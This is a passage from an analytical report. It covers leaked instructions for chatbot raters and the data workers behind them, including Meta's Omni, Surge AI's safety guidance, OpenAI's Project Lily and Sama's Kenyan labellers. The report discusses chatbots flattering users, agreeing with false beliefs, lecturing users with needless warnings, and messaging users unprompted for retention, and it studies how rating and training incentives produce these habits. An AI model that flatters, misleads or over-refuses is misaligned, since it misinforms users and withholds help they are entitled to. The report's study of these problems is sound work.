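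Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence from inside xAI. A usage target would point to commercial pressure if managers set it before the features appeared and gave it to the people who designed them. An order from Musk to make Grok more sexual would fit both explanations unless he gave a reason.

Data workers who label sexual material for a chatbot could help establish when the training data changed, if they noticed the volume of this material growing after a particular launch.

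## Leaked instructions to the people who rate chatbot answers

A reward model learns from raters' choices, so leaked rater instructions show which behaviour the raters were paid to reward. The software developer Willison (2025), commenting on Meta's leaked content standards, called such documents "some of the best documentation out there" of how chatbots can be expected to behave.

The instructions may come from the AI firm or from a vendor, which can write its own rules or add explanations to the firm's. A sentence about why Meta wants a feature is therefore strong evidence if a Meta manager wrote it, but weaker if a vendor's project leader wrote it to help new workers understand the task.

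### "Preachy" answers and Google's Mint project

In 2025 Business Insider reported on five sets of documents about "preachy" chatbot answers. In ordinary use, a preachy answer lectures or moralises, for example by responding to a simple request with an added ethical warning. One set came from Mint, a project that Outlier ran for Google.

A firm might penalise such answers to increase engagement, because people may stop using a chatbot that lectures them, or simply because it considers lectures unhelpful. The rule is about equally likely under either motive, so by Fairfield and Charman's method it hardly changes the odds of one over the other. A journalist or outside expert who links the rule to engagement is describing a plausible incentive, but would need a stated reason or a record of the decision to show that engagement was the firm's motive.

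Whatever the motive, a rule against preachiness can have side effects. Suppose a user plans to put all their savings into one company's shares and asks only for help with the form. One answer explains the form, and a second also adds a sentence about the risk. If 75 out of 100 raters consider the extra sentence preachy and pick the first answer, the reward model learns to score the answer with the warning lower by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1 points. Training on many such choices would produce a chatbot that leaves bad plans unchallenged, even though the first answer contains no flattery.

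Careful instructions can reduce this risk by distinguishing a useful warning from a lecture. As Isley and colleagues argued about receptiveness, a chatbot can disagree with someone in a way that keeps the conversation going. Raters who reward that way of disagreeing would make the chatbot less preachy without making it more likely to agree.

### Meta's Omni project

The guidelines for Omni, a Meta project to train chatbots that message users first, explicitly state a commercial aim. Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages* quotes them as saying the project would "provide value for users and ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". Workers for the vendor Alignerr were helping to train the chatbots. Business Insider saw the guidelines, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users*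 covered its report on 3 July 2025.

Several other outlets repeated the quotation, but they all took it from Business Insider, so they add no independent evidence. Meta's reply adds some, because the firm confirmed to Business Insider that it was working on the feature, according to Stuff, a South African technology site.

The feature was for chatbots that people create in Meta's AI Studio, a tool for designing characters with their own personality and memory. A chatbot could mention an earlier conversation or ask about a topic the user had raised. The Decoder reported that it could send only one follow-up, and only if the user had sent at least five messages within a 14-day period. heise online's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* instead described the 14 days as the time the chatbot has to follow up after the user starts a conversation. If the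 user ignored the message, the chatbot would not send another.

A Meta spokesperson told reporters that the feature would let people keep exploring topics that interested them and have "more meaningful conversations". heise online inferred that the real aim was customer loyalty, because more users on Meta's platforms lead to more advertisements. Meta declined to say whether the chatbots themselves would carry advertising or sponsored answers.

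The guidelines are still unusually good evidence of a commercial motive. Alignerr may have written the sentence about retention, but it would have had little reason to invent that aim for its client. The aim also fits what Meta knew from its other products. The 2020 internal presentation in the New Mexico case linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions, and a chatbot that writes first gives Meta another reason to send a notification.

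The guidelines put value for users before retention, and the feature was limited to one unanswered message. A firm might set that limit out of consideration for its users, or because people switch off notifications from an app that pesters them, in which case the limit would also serve retention.

The commercial aim of retaining users is easier to connect to the feature than to the model. Engineers can make a chatbot message users first without changing how it answers questions, while raters influence the content of its messages. According to The Decoder, Alignerr's workers entered their ratings in a Meta tool, so Meta could collect them directly. But the quoted sentence describes the project's purpose and contains no instruction to prefer the message most likely to get a reply. Ratings based on that preference would have trained the model for retention. If raters were instead scoring tact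 and relevance, they would have been improving the wording of a feature that Meta wanted for retention.

Meta guidance that became public in May 2025 dealt with the tone of its chatbots. In one voice project, Meta had contractors record speech in playful or emotional tones, sometimes in character as a wizard or an excited student. The guidance allowed a flirty tone but banned sex, politics, violence and the impersonation of real people. Some prompts invited unusually personal exchanges, and people on the project said the limits were often unclear.

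This guidance is much weaker evidence of a commercial motive than the Omni guidelines are. A voice model needs examples of many moods to sound natural, and flirtation could be one of them. The guidance also banned all sexual material, which counts against the idea that Meta consistently told its contractors to make chatbots as provocative as possible.

### Surge AI's safety guidance

In July 2025 the business magazine Inc. found an 83-page document, "Updated Safety Guidance", that Surge AI had left open to anyone with the link. It was last updated on 16 July 2024. Blum (2025), in *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public*, describes it as guidance for the contract workers who train chatbots on sensitive subjects. Surge hires these workers through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech.

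Its introduction told workers that most of the changes allowed chatbots to "do MORE than we allowed them to do before". It also said that workers who marked an answer unsafe when they personally thought it was fine might well be "misreading the rules or overthinking it". Workers who followed this guidance would mark fewer answers as unsafe, and a model trained on their scores would refuse less often.

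Many of the rules depend on how the user words the request:

| Subject | Chatbot should refuse | Chatbot may answer |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?", in general terms |
| Guns | Instructions for making a 3D gun | How manufacturers make guns, and how types of gun compare |
| Gay people | An essay claiming that they all want to push an agenda | A joke that does not insult them or put them at risk |
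| Medicine | Any request for medical advice | None; workers were to use a standard line referring the user to a professional |

The two burglary questions show how hard such rules are to write. Someone with bad intentions can easily switch from the first wording to the second, while someone writing a novel might innocently use the first. Thomas le Bonniec, a doctoral researcher in Paris who studies digital labour, told Inc. that workers must judge whether a prompt comes from curiosity or dangerous intentions. He thought this challenged the idea that annotation is unskilled work.

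The looser rules could reflect commercial pressure, since customers dislike pointless refusals. But needless refusal is also a fault in itself, and the passages that Inc. published contain no mention of revenue or engagement as a reason for the changes. Legal caution explains the medical rule better than commercial pressure does, because many people want health advice from a chatbot and a firm trying only to please users would have loosened this rule too.

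Surge told workers that claims about AI taking over the world were not a "dangerous content violation" and should be marked "Unrelated to Safety". Workers may simply have been sorting text by whether it could help someone do harm, as a recipe for a weapon could and a prediction about AI does not. Someone who feared an AI takeover could have written the same rule, so the instruction probably doesn't deserve the criticism it attracted. Inc. took it to mean that superintelligent AI was no cause for concern, and le Bonniec saw "techno-solutionist" thinking in it.

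Surge took the document offline after Inc. contacted it. A spokesperson said that it was "several years old" and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were intentionally provocative so that models could learn to recognise danger. The document had been updated only a year before, which is hard to reconcile with the stated age, although Surge may have written the first version much earlier. The claim about research is more plausible. Researchers also need workers to label examples, so the instructions do not show that a client received the results.

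Inc. reported that Surge's clients included Google and OpenAI, and Futurism named Anthropic's Claude as one of the models that Surge's contractors train. Neither article connects this document to a particular client or model. The document is therefore good evidence of what Surge told workers to accept in 2024, but it does not show that these instructions made any chatbot more permissive.

A second Surge document is more clearly connected to a model. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a spreadsheet of sites that workers were to use or avoid while helping train Claude to write better answers. The spreadsheet was in an open Google Drive folder until Business Insider alerted the company. The list could influence which facts and viewpoints appear in the examples Claude learns from, but it contains no rule about flattery or warmth.

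A company might ban a website because its information is unreliable, its articles are behind a paywall, or its publisher objects to AI firms using its work. Only the first reason concerns the quality of the answers, and the last would be legal caution. Tom's Guide attributes the spreadsheet to Surge, so the choice of sites is not in itself evidence of a decision at Anthropic.

The two Surge documents became public because someone had set the sharing permissions carelessly. Scale AI had made the same mistake earlier in 2025 and began restricting access to its documents after Business Insider reported it. Accidental leaks like these avoid a common problem with internal documents, which is that an aggrieved employee chose which ones to hand over, though journalists still chose which passages to print.

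### OpenAI's Project Lily

The most recent leak appeared on 14 September 2026, when Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, users' prompts and the rating system. The documents included instructions for reviewers to train ChatGPT to be less sycophantic and to stop describing itself as if it were human. The instruction to reduce sycophancy contradicts the simple story that AI firms pay people to make their chatbots flattering.

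A reviewer chooses a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation. The reviewer summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) gives more of the criteria, drawing on 404 Media's reporting. Reviewers check for flattery, condescension, emojis and too much "AI-speak". ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to" or tell a user "I know what that's like". Meta's content standards, by contrast, contained no restriction on a chatbot claiming to be a real person.

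One reviewer, who earned more than $50 an hour, called the work "very rote" and said that the rules kept changing and often conflicted. Conflicting rules can weaken the effect of an instruction. Suppose reviewers compare a plain answer with a gushing one. Half of them put the rule against flattery first, and 90% of that group pick the plain answer. The other half put warmth first, and only 30% of them pick it. Overall, 60% of reviewers pick the plain answer, and the reward model learns to score it 0.4 points higher. If every reviewer had put the rule against flattery first, the gap would have been 2.2 points.

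Lily's reviewers are also poorly placed to catch sycophantic answers that agree with a user's false belief about, for example, a drug or a tax rule. According to Tech Times UK, they flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade accuracy, which other teams presumably do. They can easily see that an answer calls the user a genius, but without checking the facts they may give a high score to one that calmly agrees with a mistake. Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reward model.

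The dashboard sometimes shows reviewers a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, including past requests and where the person may live. OpenAI has said that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. With this summary, reviewers could notice when an answer panders to a user's known opinions, although none of the published criteria includes this check.

The summary also poses a privacy risk, and OpenAI's published replies deal mainly with that risk. The company told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a model designed to remove personal information, and acknowledged that some sensitive details still get through. It did not answer when 404 Media asked where it tells users that people may read their chats. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI pointed to a help page after the article appeared.

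Other firms also have people review users' chats. Anthropic confirmed that it does this for users who opt in, and said it removes account identifiers first. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Meta's reviewers come through Alignerr and Outlier, and Fortune (2025) relayed accounts from four who said they saw unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on other clients' projects.

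Lily does not show that OpenAI put its users' welfare ahead of its income, because by September 2026 the firm had commercial reasons to reduce flattery. Families and the state of Florida were suing it over sycophantic answers, and a growing share of its revenue came from businesses, which have little use for praise. A sincere wish to improve the chatbot would have led to the same instructions.

The leaked instructions date from 2026, so they cannot show what OpenAI told raters before the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. They do show that the firm doesn't always pay its raters to reward flattery. They are also compatible with OpenAI's post-mortem, which said ordinary users' clicks were part of the cause.

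### Leaked rules and published rules

Some firms publish part of what they want from their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is meant to make the firm's approach to model behaviour more transparent and to invite public discussion. OpenAI revises the document as it learns from users, and has waived copyright so that anyone can reuse the text. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps.

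The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, and the Lily documents show that OpenAI also paid people to mark it down. The leak is useful evidence of how seriously OpenAI took the rule, because hiring hundreds of reviewers to apply a principle costs far more than announcing it. Even so, the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released its flattering update in 2025, and written rules, public or secret, did not prevent other reward signals from producing the opposite behaviour.

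In its May 2025 system prompt for Claude 4, Anthropic told the model to skip flattery and not to open by praising the user's question. It also told Claude not to explain at length why it was refusing a request, because this comes across as preachy. Evidence of a dislike of preachy answers can therefore be found outside leaked documents. The prompt also suggests that training had not fully removed either habit, since a firm has little reason to forbid something its model never does.

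System prompts are easier to connect to a chatbot's behaviour than rater instructions. Claude receives its system prompt with every conversation in the app, and an outside researcher can run the model with and without a given line and compare the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same with a Lily guide, because its effect depends on thousands of ratings and on how engineers used them.

Published rules also tend to leave out the business reason for a product. Meta mentioned meaningful conversations when it explained Omni publicly, but cited retention in its leaked guidelines for workers. Both reasons may be true, but only the leaked one helps establish the commercial motive. Leaks can be equally useful when they conflict with a firm's stated policies, as Meta's content standards did.

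### From an instruction to a released model

Engineers decide how raters' choices affect a chatbot's answers, and the instructions do not record those decisions. The engineers may discard the work of raters who disagree with the rest, or use the ratings only to test a finished model. Cox writes that the aim of Lily is to improve ChatGPT's answers, which could mean training a reward model on the ratings, or using them to compare two versions and release the better one.

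If engineers do train on the ratings, the effect depends on their weight. Suppose that paid reviewers follow an instruction against flattery and pick the candid answer 80% of the time, while ordinary users pick the flattering one 60% of the time. A reward model trained on the reviewers would favour the candid answer by 1.39 points, and one trained on the users would favour the flattering answer by 0.41. If w is the reviewers' share of the total weight, the candid answer scores higher only when

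1.39w > 0.41(1 − w)

which means that w must be more than about 23%. At 50%, the candid answer wins by 0.49 points. At 10%, the flattering answer wins by 0.23, and training makes the chatbot more flattering even though every paid reviewer received an instruction to prevent it. Someone who saw only the leaked guide would predict the wrong result.

It is also hard to tell which model the ratings affected. Vendors run projects under code names, and a client may use the results in several models or in one that it never releases. The Surge guidance cannot be matched to a client. The clients for Mint, Omni and Lily are known, but a journalist would still need the client's training records to learn which version of Gemini, Meta's chatbots or ChatGPT used the ratings.

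## The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text for OpenAI

The best-known investigation of data work is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), which TIME published in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT launched. Perrigo reported that workers in Nairobi had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence so that OpenAI could train a classifier to detect such text. Their employer was Sama, a San Francisco vendor that marketed itself as an "ethical AI" company. OpenAI confirmed how it used the labels, whereas leaked instructions seldom reveal which model the raters' work went into.

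Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents from both firms, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. Most of what the firms dispute comes from the interviews rather than the documents.

### The contracts and the pay

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it text that November. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 per hour of work.

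| | Perrigo's documents and interviews | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $1.44 for junior labellers, up to $2 for the quality analysts who checked their work | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers said they could attend only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |

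Junior labellers made up most of the teams. Their basic salary was about $170 a month, plus $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for accuracy and speed. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. Sama said the $12.50 OpenAI paid also had to cover infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders, and declined to say which jobs paid close to the top figure of $3.74, which is 30% of what OpenAI paid. Sama's other costs are unknown, so it is unclear how much of the rest was profit.

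The dispute over the number of passages is harder to settle. The passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Someone reading 240 words a minute without a break gets through about 130,000 words in a nine-hour shift, so they could read 250 passages only if the average length was no more than about 520 words. OpenAI valued the work at about $150,000, less than the full value of the contracts because Sama ended them early. If OpenAI paid all of that at the hourly rate, it bought 12,000 hours, or about 1,330 shifts. The teams would then have labelled about 93,000 passages at 70 a shift, or about 330,000 at 250 a shift. Perrigo writes that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands" of passages, which fits Sama's figure of 70 better. But several people may have labelled the same passage, and the employees were describing what managers expected, which may have been more than they achieved.

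The pay records are good evidence of pressure to keep labour costs down, but they show less clearly which firm was responsible. OpenAI said that it set no productivity targets and that Sama managed pay and mental health care. Sama did set the wages, but OpenAI chose a vendor whose workers live where wages are low, and it could have made better pay a condition of the contracts. Doubling a junior labeller's hourly wage of $1.44 for all 12,000 hours would have cost about $17,000 before tax. When the article appeared, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $29 billion. It could clearly have afforded the higher wage, so the low pay probably reflects the usual price of such labour.

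### The harm and the early end of the work

All four employees told Perrigo the work had mentally scarred them. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of sexual abuse, and said that by Friday the week's reading had left him disturbed. Another said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual counselling. OpenAI replied that it had understood Sama to offer such counselling, limit workers' exposure to explicit material and let them refuse any task without penalty.

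Four interviews are too few to show how many of the three dozen workers suffered lasting harm, and those who had suffered may have been more willing to talk. But the risk of harm was foreseeable. Sama paid a bonus for explicit material and provided counsellors, so its managers evidently knew the work was unpleasant.

In February 2022, Sama also began a pilot project, apparently unrelated to ChatGPT, to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 images and charged $787.50. A billing document listed some of them as "C4", OpenAI's category for child sexual abuse. Sama said OpenAI added instructions about illegal categories only after the work began, and that Sama ended the pilot as soon as its East African staff objected. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 images and had not opened the files.

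Sama then cancelled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early. It said the image project was the reason, but four employees said their managers had blamed an article that Perrigo published on 14 February about Sama's content moderators, who reviewed violent and abusive posts for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive wrote to senior colleagues that they would be "winding down the OpenAI work". The timing fits the managers' explanation well, but the image project was under way in the same month, and either could have been enough. In both accounts, Sama acted after a scandal or the threat of one, although some labellers had already been struggling for weeks.

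The workers had mixed feelings about the decision. When managers said they no longer wanted to expose staff to such material, some replied that the job supported their families. Most moved to other projects without the $70 bonus, which had been nearly 30% of a junior labeller's pay before commission. Others lost their jobs.

### From a label to a filter

OpenAI needed the labels because its earlier model, GPT-3, had learned from hundreds of billions of words of web text and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. Removing the abuse from that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades, so OpenAI used the labels to train a classifier to do it.

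Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, describe how OpenAI built its abuse classifier. The paper appeared five months after Sama delivered its last labels, and the "external annotators" it mentions may have included Sama's workers. The process had five main steps:

1. Researchers define the categories. There were five broad ones (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), with grades of severity. For example, "V1" was a threat or support for violence, and "V2" was extremely graphic violence.
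2. Software selects passages for people to read.
3. Annotators label each passage, following written instructions with examples of borderline cases.
4. Engineers train a small language model on the labels until it can estimate the probability that a new passage belongs to each category.
5. Engineers run the classifier on other text and remove or block whatever scores above a chosen level.

The second step explains why the job was so unpleasant. Abuse is rare in ordinary use. Only 0.04% of the user prompts that OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so a labeller reading 250 random prompts a shift would find one about every ten shifts. OpenAI therefore used the current version of the classifier to pick out passages that it scored as likely abuse or could not classify with confidence. In one experiment, about 40% of the passages chosen this way fell into an undesired category, compared with 3.4%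 of random ones. At those rates, a labeller reading 250 passages a shift would see about 100 abusive ones instead of nine. The method saves money and labour, but it exposes labellers to a concentration of the worst material. Markov and colleagues selected passages from OpenAI's own traffic, whereas much of Sama's text seemed to come from the web, so Sama's share of abusive passages may have been different.

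The third step required some judgement. In March 2022, a Sama employee was labelling an explicit story in which one character's consent was ambiguous. She asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. The document Perrigo saw contains no reply. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss cases like this and made its instructions more concrete afterwards, so that annotators relied less on their own judgement.

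An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's employees had contributed to a detector that was eventually built into ChatGPT, where it could stop abusive answers before users saw them. The spokesperson said the work had also helped remove toxic text from the training data of tools like ChatGPT. Unlike blocking answers, filtering training data changes what later models learn.

OpenAI's confirmation connects identifiable workers to a particular safety component, the detector. It is credible because OpenAI had little to gain from admitting a link to such badly paid work. But it doesn't show how much of the detector's training data came from Sama, or how much worse the detector would have been without that data.

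### Whether low pay changed what the filter blocked

Low pay and high targets could have affected the classifier if hurried workers overlooked abuse or marked harmless text as abusive. Perrigo did not claim that this happened, and his article contains no evidence of it. To test this, an investigator would need to compare labels made under different conditions and then train a classifier on each set.

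OpenAI also checked the labels for mistakes. For each category, auditors reviewed ten passages that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the model had rated as probably undesired, looking for harmless passages wrongly marked and undesired ones missed. Overall accuracy would have been a poor check, because about 97% of randomly chosen passages were harmless and a worker could have scored that high by marking everything as safe. Engineers also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half and used it to check the labels in the other. If more than 30% of a sample of the labels that didn't match the model's predictions were wrong, annotators relabelled all the mismatched passages.

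Some of the errors that Markov and colleagues found came from the mix of training examples, not from careless labelling. An early version of the model scored "black women" as hateful with high confidence. Too many of the training examples containing such words were abusive, so the model learned to react to the words themselves. OpenAI reduced the problem by adding 69,000 artificial examples. The categories also reflected decisions made far from Nairobi. Much of the data came from an American context, one category of sexual content roughly followed American law, and only about 5% of the training samples were in languages other than English.

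How much the filter blocks also depends on the level that engineers choose in the final step. If a passage scores 0.6, a filter set at 0.5 blocks it and one set at 0.8 lets it through. A firm that wanted a more permissive chatbot could raise the level without changing any labels.

### Whether the filter was a commercial product

Perrigo describes GPT-3 as "a difficult sell" because of its abusive remarks. The description suggests that OpenAI built the filter because businesses and the public would not accept a chatbot that produced abuse. On this view, the safety work was product development, done so that OpenAI would have something it could sell.

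The first two steps of this argument are sound. OpenAI's researchers gave a commercial reason for the classifier, writing that customers sometimes need to control a model's output to reduce "brand risk". But they also wanted to ensure that models follow the firm's policies, to reduce misuse and, in the longer term, to make very capable AI systems reliable. The conclusion doesn't follow from the need for a filter, because a product can require something that its makers also want for other reasons, just as a car needs brakes to sell and the engineers who design them may also want to prevent crashes.

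Safety and sales motives might be easier to separate where they would lead to different filters. A firm interested only in sales would tend to permit whatever paying customers wanted, however harmful. Blocking sexual content involving children does not help separate the motives, because safety, sales and the law all require it. Erotic text for adults is a more useful case. OpenAI's 2022 classifier treated it as undesired, but in 2025, under pressure to win back users, the company announced plans to permit it. This suggests that demand affects what OpenAI permits, but it is weak evidence about a decision made four years earlier, and a firm can want to protect users without objecting to erotica.

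The size of the contract doesn't reveal OpenAI's motive either, because a firm that cared deeply about safety and one that cared only about sales could both have spent $150,000 on labels. In Fairfield and Charman's terms, the purchase has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Perrigo quotes no message from OpenAI about why it wanted the filter. Judging by the published evidence, both motives probably contributed, but nobody can tell which was stronger.

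### Court cases and the end of Sama

In January 2023, Sama announced that it would stop all work with sensitive content, including a $3.9 million moderation contract with Facebook. About 200 people in Nairobi lost their jobs. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI*, Perrigo's article about Facebook had by then led to a lawsuit in Kenya, and the workers it affected later voted to form a union.

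The lawsuits have mostly concerned Facebook moderation rather than labelling for OpenAI. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, reports on a suit by 30 former moderators for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, an average of 120 million each. One of them accuses Meta and Sama of abuse, intimidation and dismissing people who did not conform. These allegations concern working conditions, not model behaviour.

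A central legal question is whether a client can avoid responsibility because a vendor employed the workers. Kenya's High Court partly answered this in a different kind of case, in which two Ethiopians and a Kenyan institute allege that Facebook's algorithms spread hatred during the war in Tigray. Meta argued that Kenyan law did not apply to it because it is not registered in Kenya. The court took jurisdiction because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed (Gathimba, 2026, *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*). Outsourced work can therefore help bring a foreign firm before a Kenyan court, although the ruling does not make that firm the workers' employer.

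Sama is closing. In April 2026, it gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Perrigo reported on 9 November, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (2026), that the company had told its creditors it was winding down and selling its assets. The lawsuits Sama cited may well have contributed, but losing a contract that employed more than a thousand people presumably did too, and a failing company has an incentive to blame those who sued it.

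The closure makes it harder for former workers to get compensation from Sama, so their claims against Meta matter more. A week later, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) described a campaign by The Oversight Lab, an African human rights organisation. The group wants compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter outsourcing rules. It argues that workers now have to pursue a contractor while the firm that benefited stays uninvolved.

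Workers have also organised outside the courts. The Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group, campaigns for higher pay, better mental health services and benefits, and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reported that the group held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026. Its bargaining position is weak because clients and vendors can leave. In March 2024, for example, Scale AI's platform Remotasks closed thousands of accounts in African countries.

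The work may be changing too. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested general AI models by giving them a written moderation policy and a social media post, then asking for the single best label and a confidence score from 1 to 5. A firm that used this method could need far fewer people to read abusive text, though it would still need some to check the model's labels.

### Paid to write as a lover

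The association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, had labelled data for Sama in Nairobi and took a second job because the pay did not cover his basic needs. *The Quiet Cost of Emotional Labor* (Asia, 2025) describes his work for New Media Services, which paid him $0.05 a message to hold romantic and sexual conversations under invented identities. He played three to five identities at a time, some male and some female, and often took over conversations that a colleague had begun. He would have had to send 29 messages an hour to match the $1.44 an hour paid to a junior labeller on the OpenAI project.

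The company tracked response time, message counts and customer engagement. It threatened to dismiss workers who fell behind or give them fewer assignments. A confidentiality agreement kept Asia from telling his wife what he did, and he writes that the work damaged his marriage, his faith and his sense of who he was. This is direct evidence of a commercial incentive to prolong intimate conversations, but the incentive acted on a human writer rather than an AI model.

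Its connection to AI is much less certain. Asia suspected that the company was using his messages to train AI companions, or that customers believed they were already talking to one. Customers asked whether he was real, the company recorded everything, and several workers could share a character without the customer noticing, but all this would also be true of an ordinary paid chat service with fake profiles. The company also tested workers to make sure they were not bots. It could have done this because it was collecting human writing for training, or equally because it did not want staff to automate their replies. Asia writes that the company never clarified the matter.

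Other accounts are firmer than this. In his preface, Asia writes that much of his work involved "impersonating and training AI companions". Koebler calls him the human labour behind "AI sex bots", and the Data Workers' Inquiry, the research project that published his testimony, lists him among its "AI impersonators". Asia is a good source on what he wrote and earned, but establishing that a chatbot learned from his messages would require the company's contracts or a client's training records.

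### Workers who study their own workplaces

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to investigate their own workplaces. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers’ Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues trace the idea to a 100-item questionnaire that Karl Marx addressed to French workers in 1880. Marx thought only workers could fully describe the conditions they endured. The organisers, who include academics, activists and a data worker, combined Marx's approach with a research tradition in which the people under study help choose the questions and use the answers to bring about change.

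Between 2023 and 2025, 25 workers from ten countries took part and produced 21 works, including reports, comics, podcasts and films. Each worker chose a question, learned research methods and interviewed or surveyed colleagues with an adviser's help. Local lawyers checked the results before publication. Asia interviewed seven colleagues. Botlhokwa Ranta, a former Facebook moderator at Sama, recorded the experiences of migrant women there, including sexual violence and their dependence on work visas. During this work she learned that some dismissed migrants were stranded in Nairobi, and the project helped raise money that enabled 11 women to go home.

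Workers will probably tell a colleague things they would not tell a reporter or a manager. The method is therefore well suited to finding problems that outsiders would not think to ask about, such as the link between a worker's visa and their willingness to complain.

The project is poorly suited to measuring how common those problems are. The organisers accepted only people already involved in organising, partly because such workers knew how to handle the risks of speaking out. These workers are likely to have stronger complaints than average, and they also chose whom to interview. The project openly aims to support workers' campaigns, so its published works are more likely to document grievances than satisfactory jobs.

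Participants received €35 an hour for 50 to 70 hours of work, a total of €1,750 to €2,450. For a junior labeller on the OpenAI project, that would have been more than seven months' pay before commission. The organisers chose the rate to match the wage of a new researcher in Germany, and unpaid research would have excluded the people with the least money. But someone who hoped for more work from the project might have been reluctant to contradict its organisers.

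Confidentiality agreements also make it harder for data workers to speak publicly. Three moderators in Germany named their employer, Telus Digital, and its client, Meta, but used false names and had a producer distort their voices. Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan data worker in Colombia, published under her own name but agreed with her colleagues not to name the platforms or their clients. Leaving out those names protects people's jobs but prevents readers from connecting the work to any particular model.

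## Whether poor working conditions change how a model behaves

Data workers outside Nairobi also face low pay and tight targets. People who rate chatbot answers in the United States and Europe describe unpaid hours, short time limits and sudden dismissals, and some think the models are worse as a result. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* argues that workers have too little control over their work and that this leads to "higher-risk AI systems". It is by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises staff and contractors at Google's parent company, and TechEquity, a campaigning non-profit. Their evidence about working conditions is fairly good. Whether those conditions change what a chatbot does depends on the kind of mistakes they cause, which researchers know much less about.

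### Raters in the United States

AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers and interviewed 15 in depth. The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, or $22,620 over a full year. A quarter of the workers relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% received pay for waiting. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would effectively earn about $11.76 an hour.

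Two of the findings concern the quality of the work. About 87% of respondents regularly received tasks for which they had not been adequately trained. Among those given estimated completion times, more than half felt these were often too short to do the task accurately.

Raters are well placed to know that ten minutes was not enough to check a medical claim, but not to know how often they chose the wrong answer or whether a colleague's rating cancelled theirs out. A union probably also reaches discontented workers more easily than contented ones. Even a random sample of 160 would have a margin of error of about eight points on a figure near 50%, such as the 52% who believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs.

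Google gets many of its ratings through the vendor GlobalLogic. In September 2025 the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic's general raters started at $16 an hour and its more specialised "super raters" at $21. One rater had to read, fact-check and rate answers of about 500 words each, and her time limit for each task had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. At 240 words a minute, two such answers take about four minutes to read, so the shorter limit cut the time left for checking and judging them from about 26 minutes to 11.

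Google had sometimes asked for less checking in the first place. In its 2023 guidelines for rating Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, Google told workers to grade some answers "based on your current knowledge or quick web search" and said a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. In one example from the training documents, contractors had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation.

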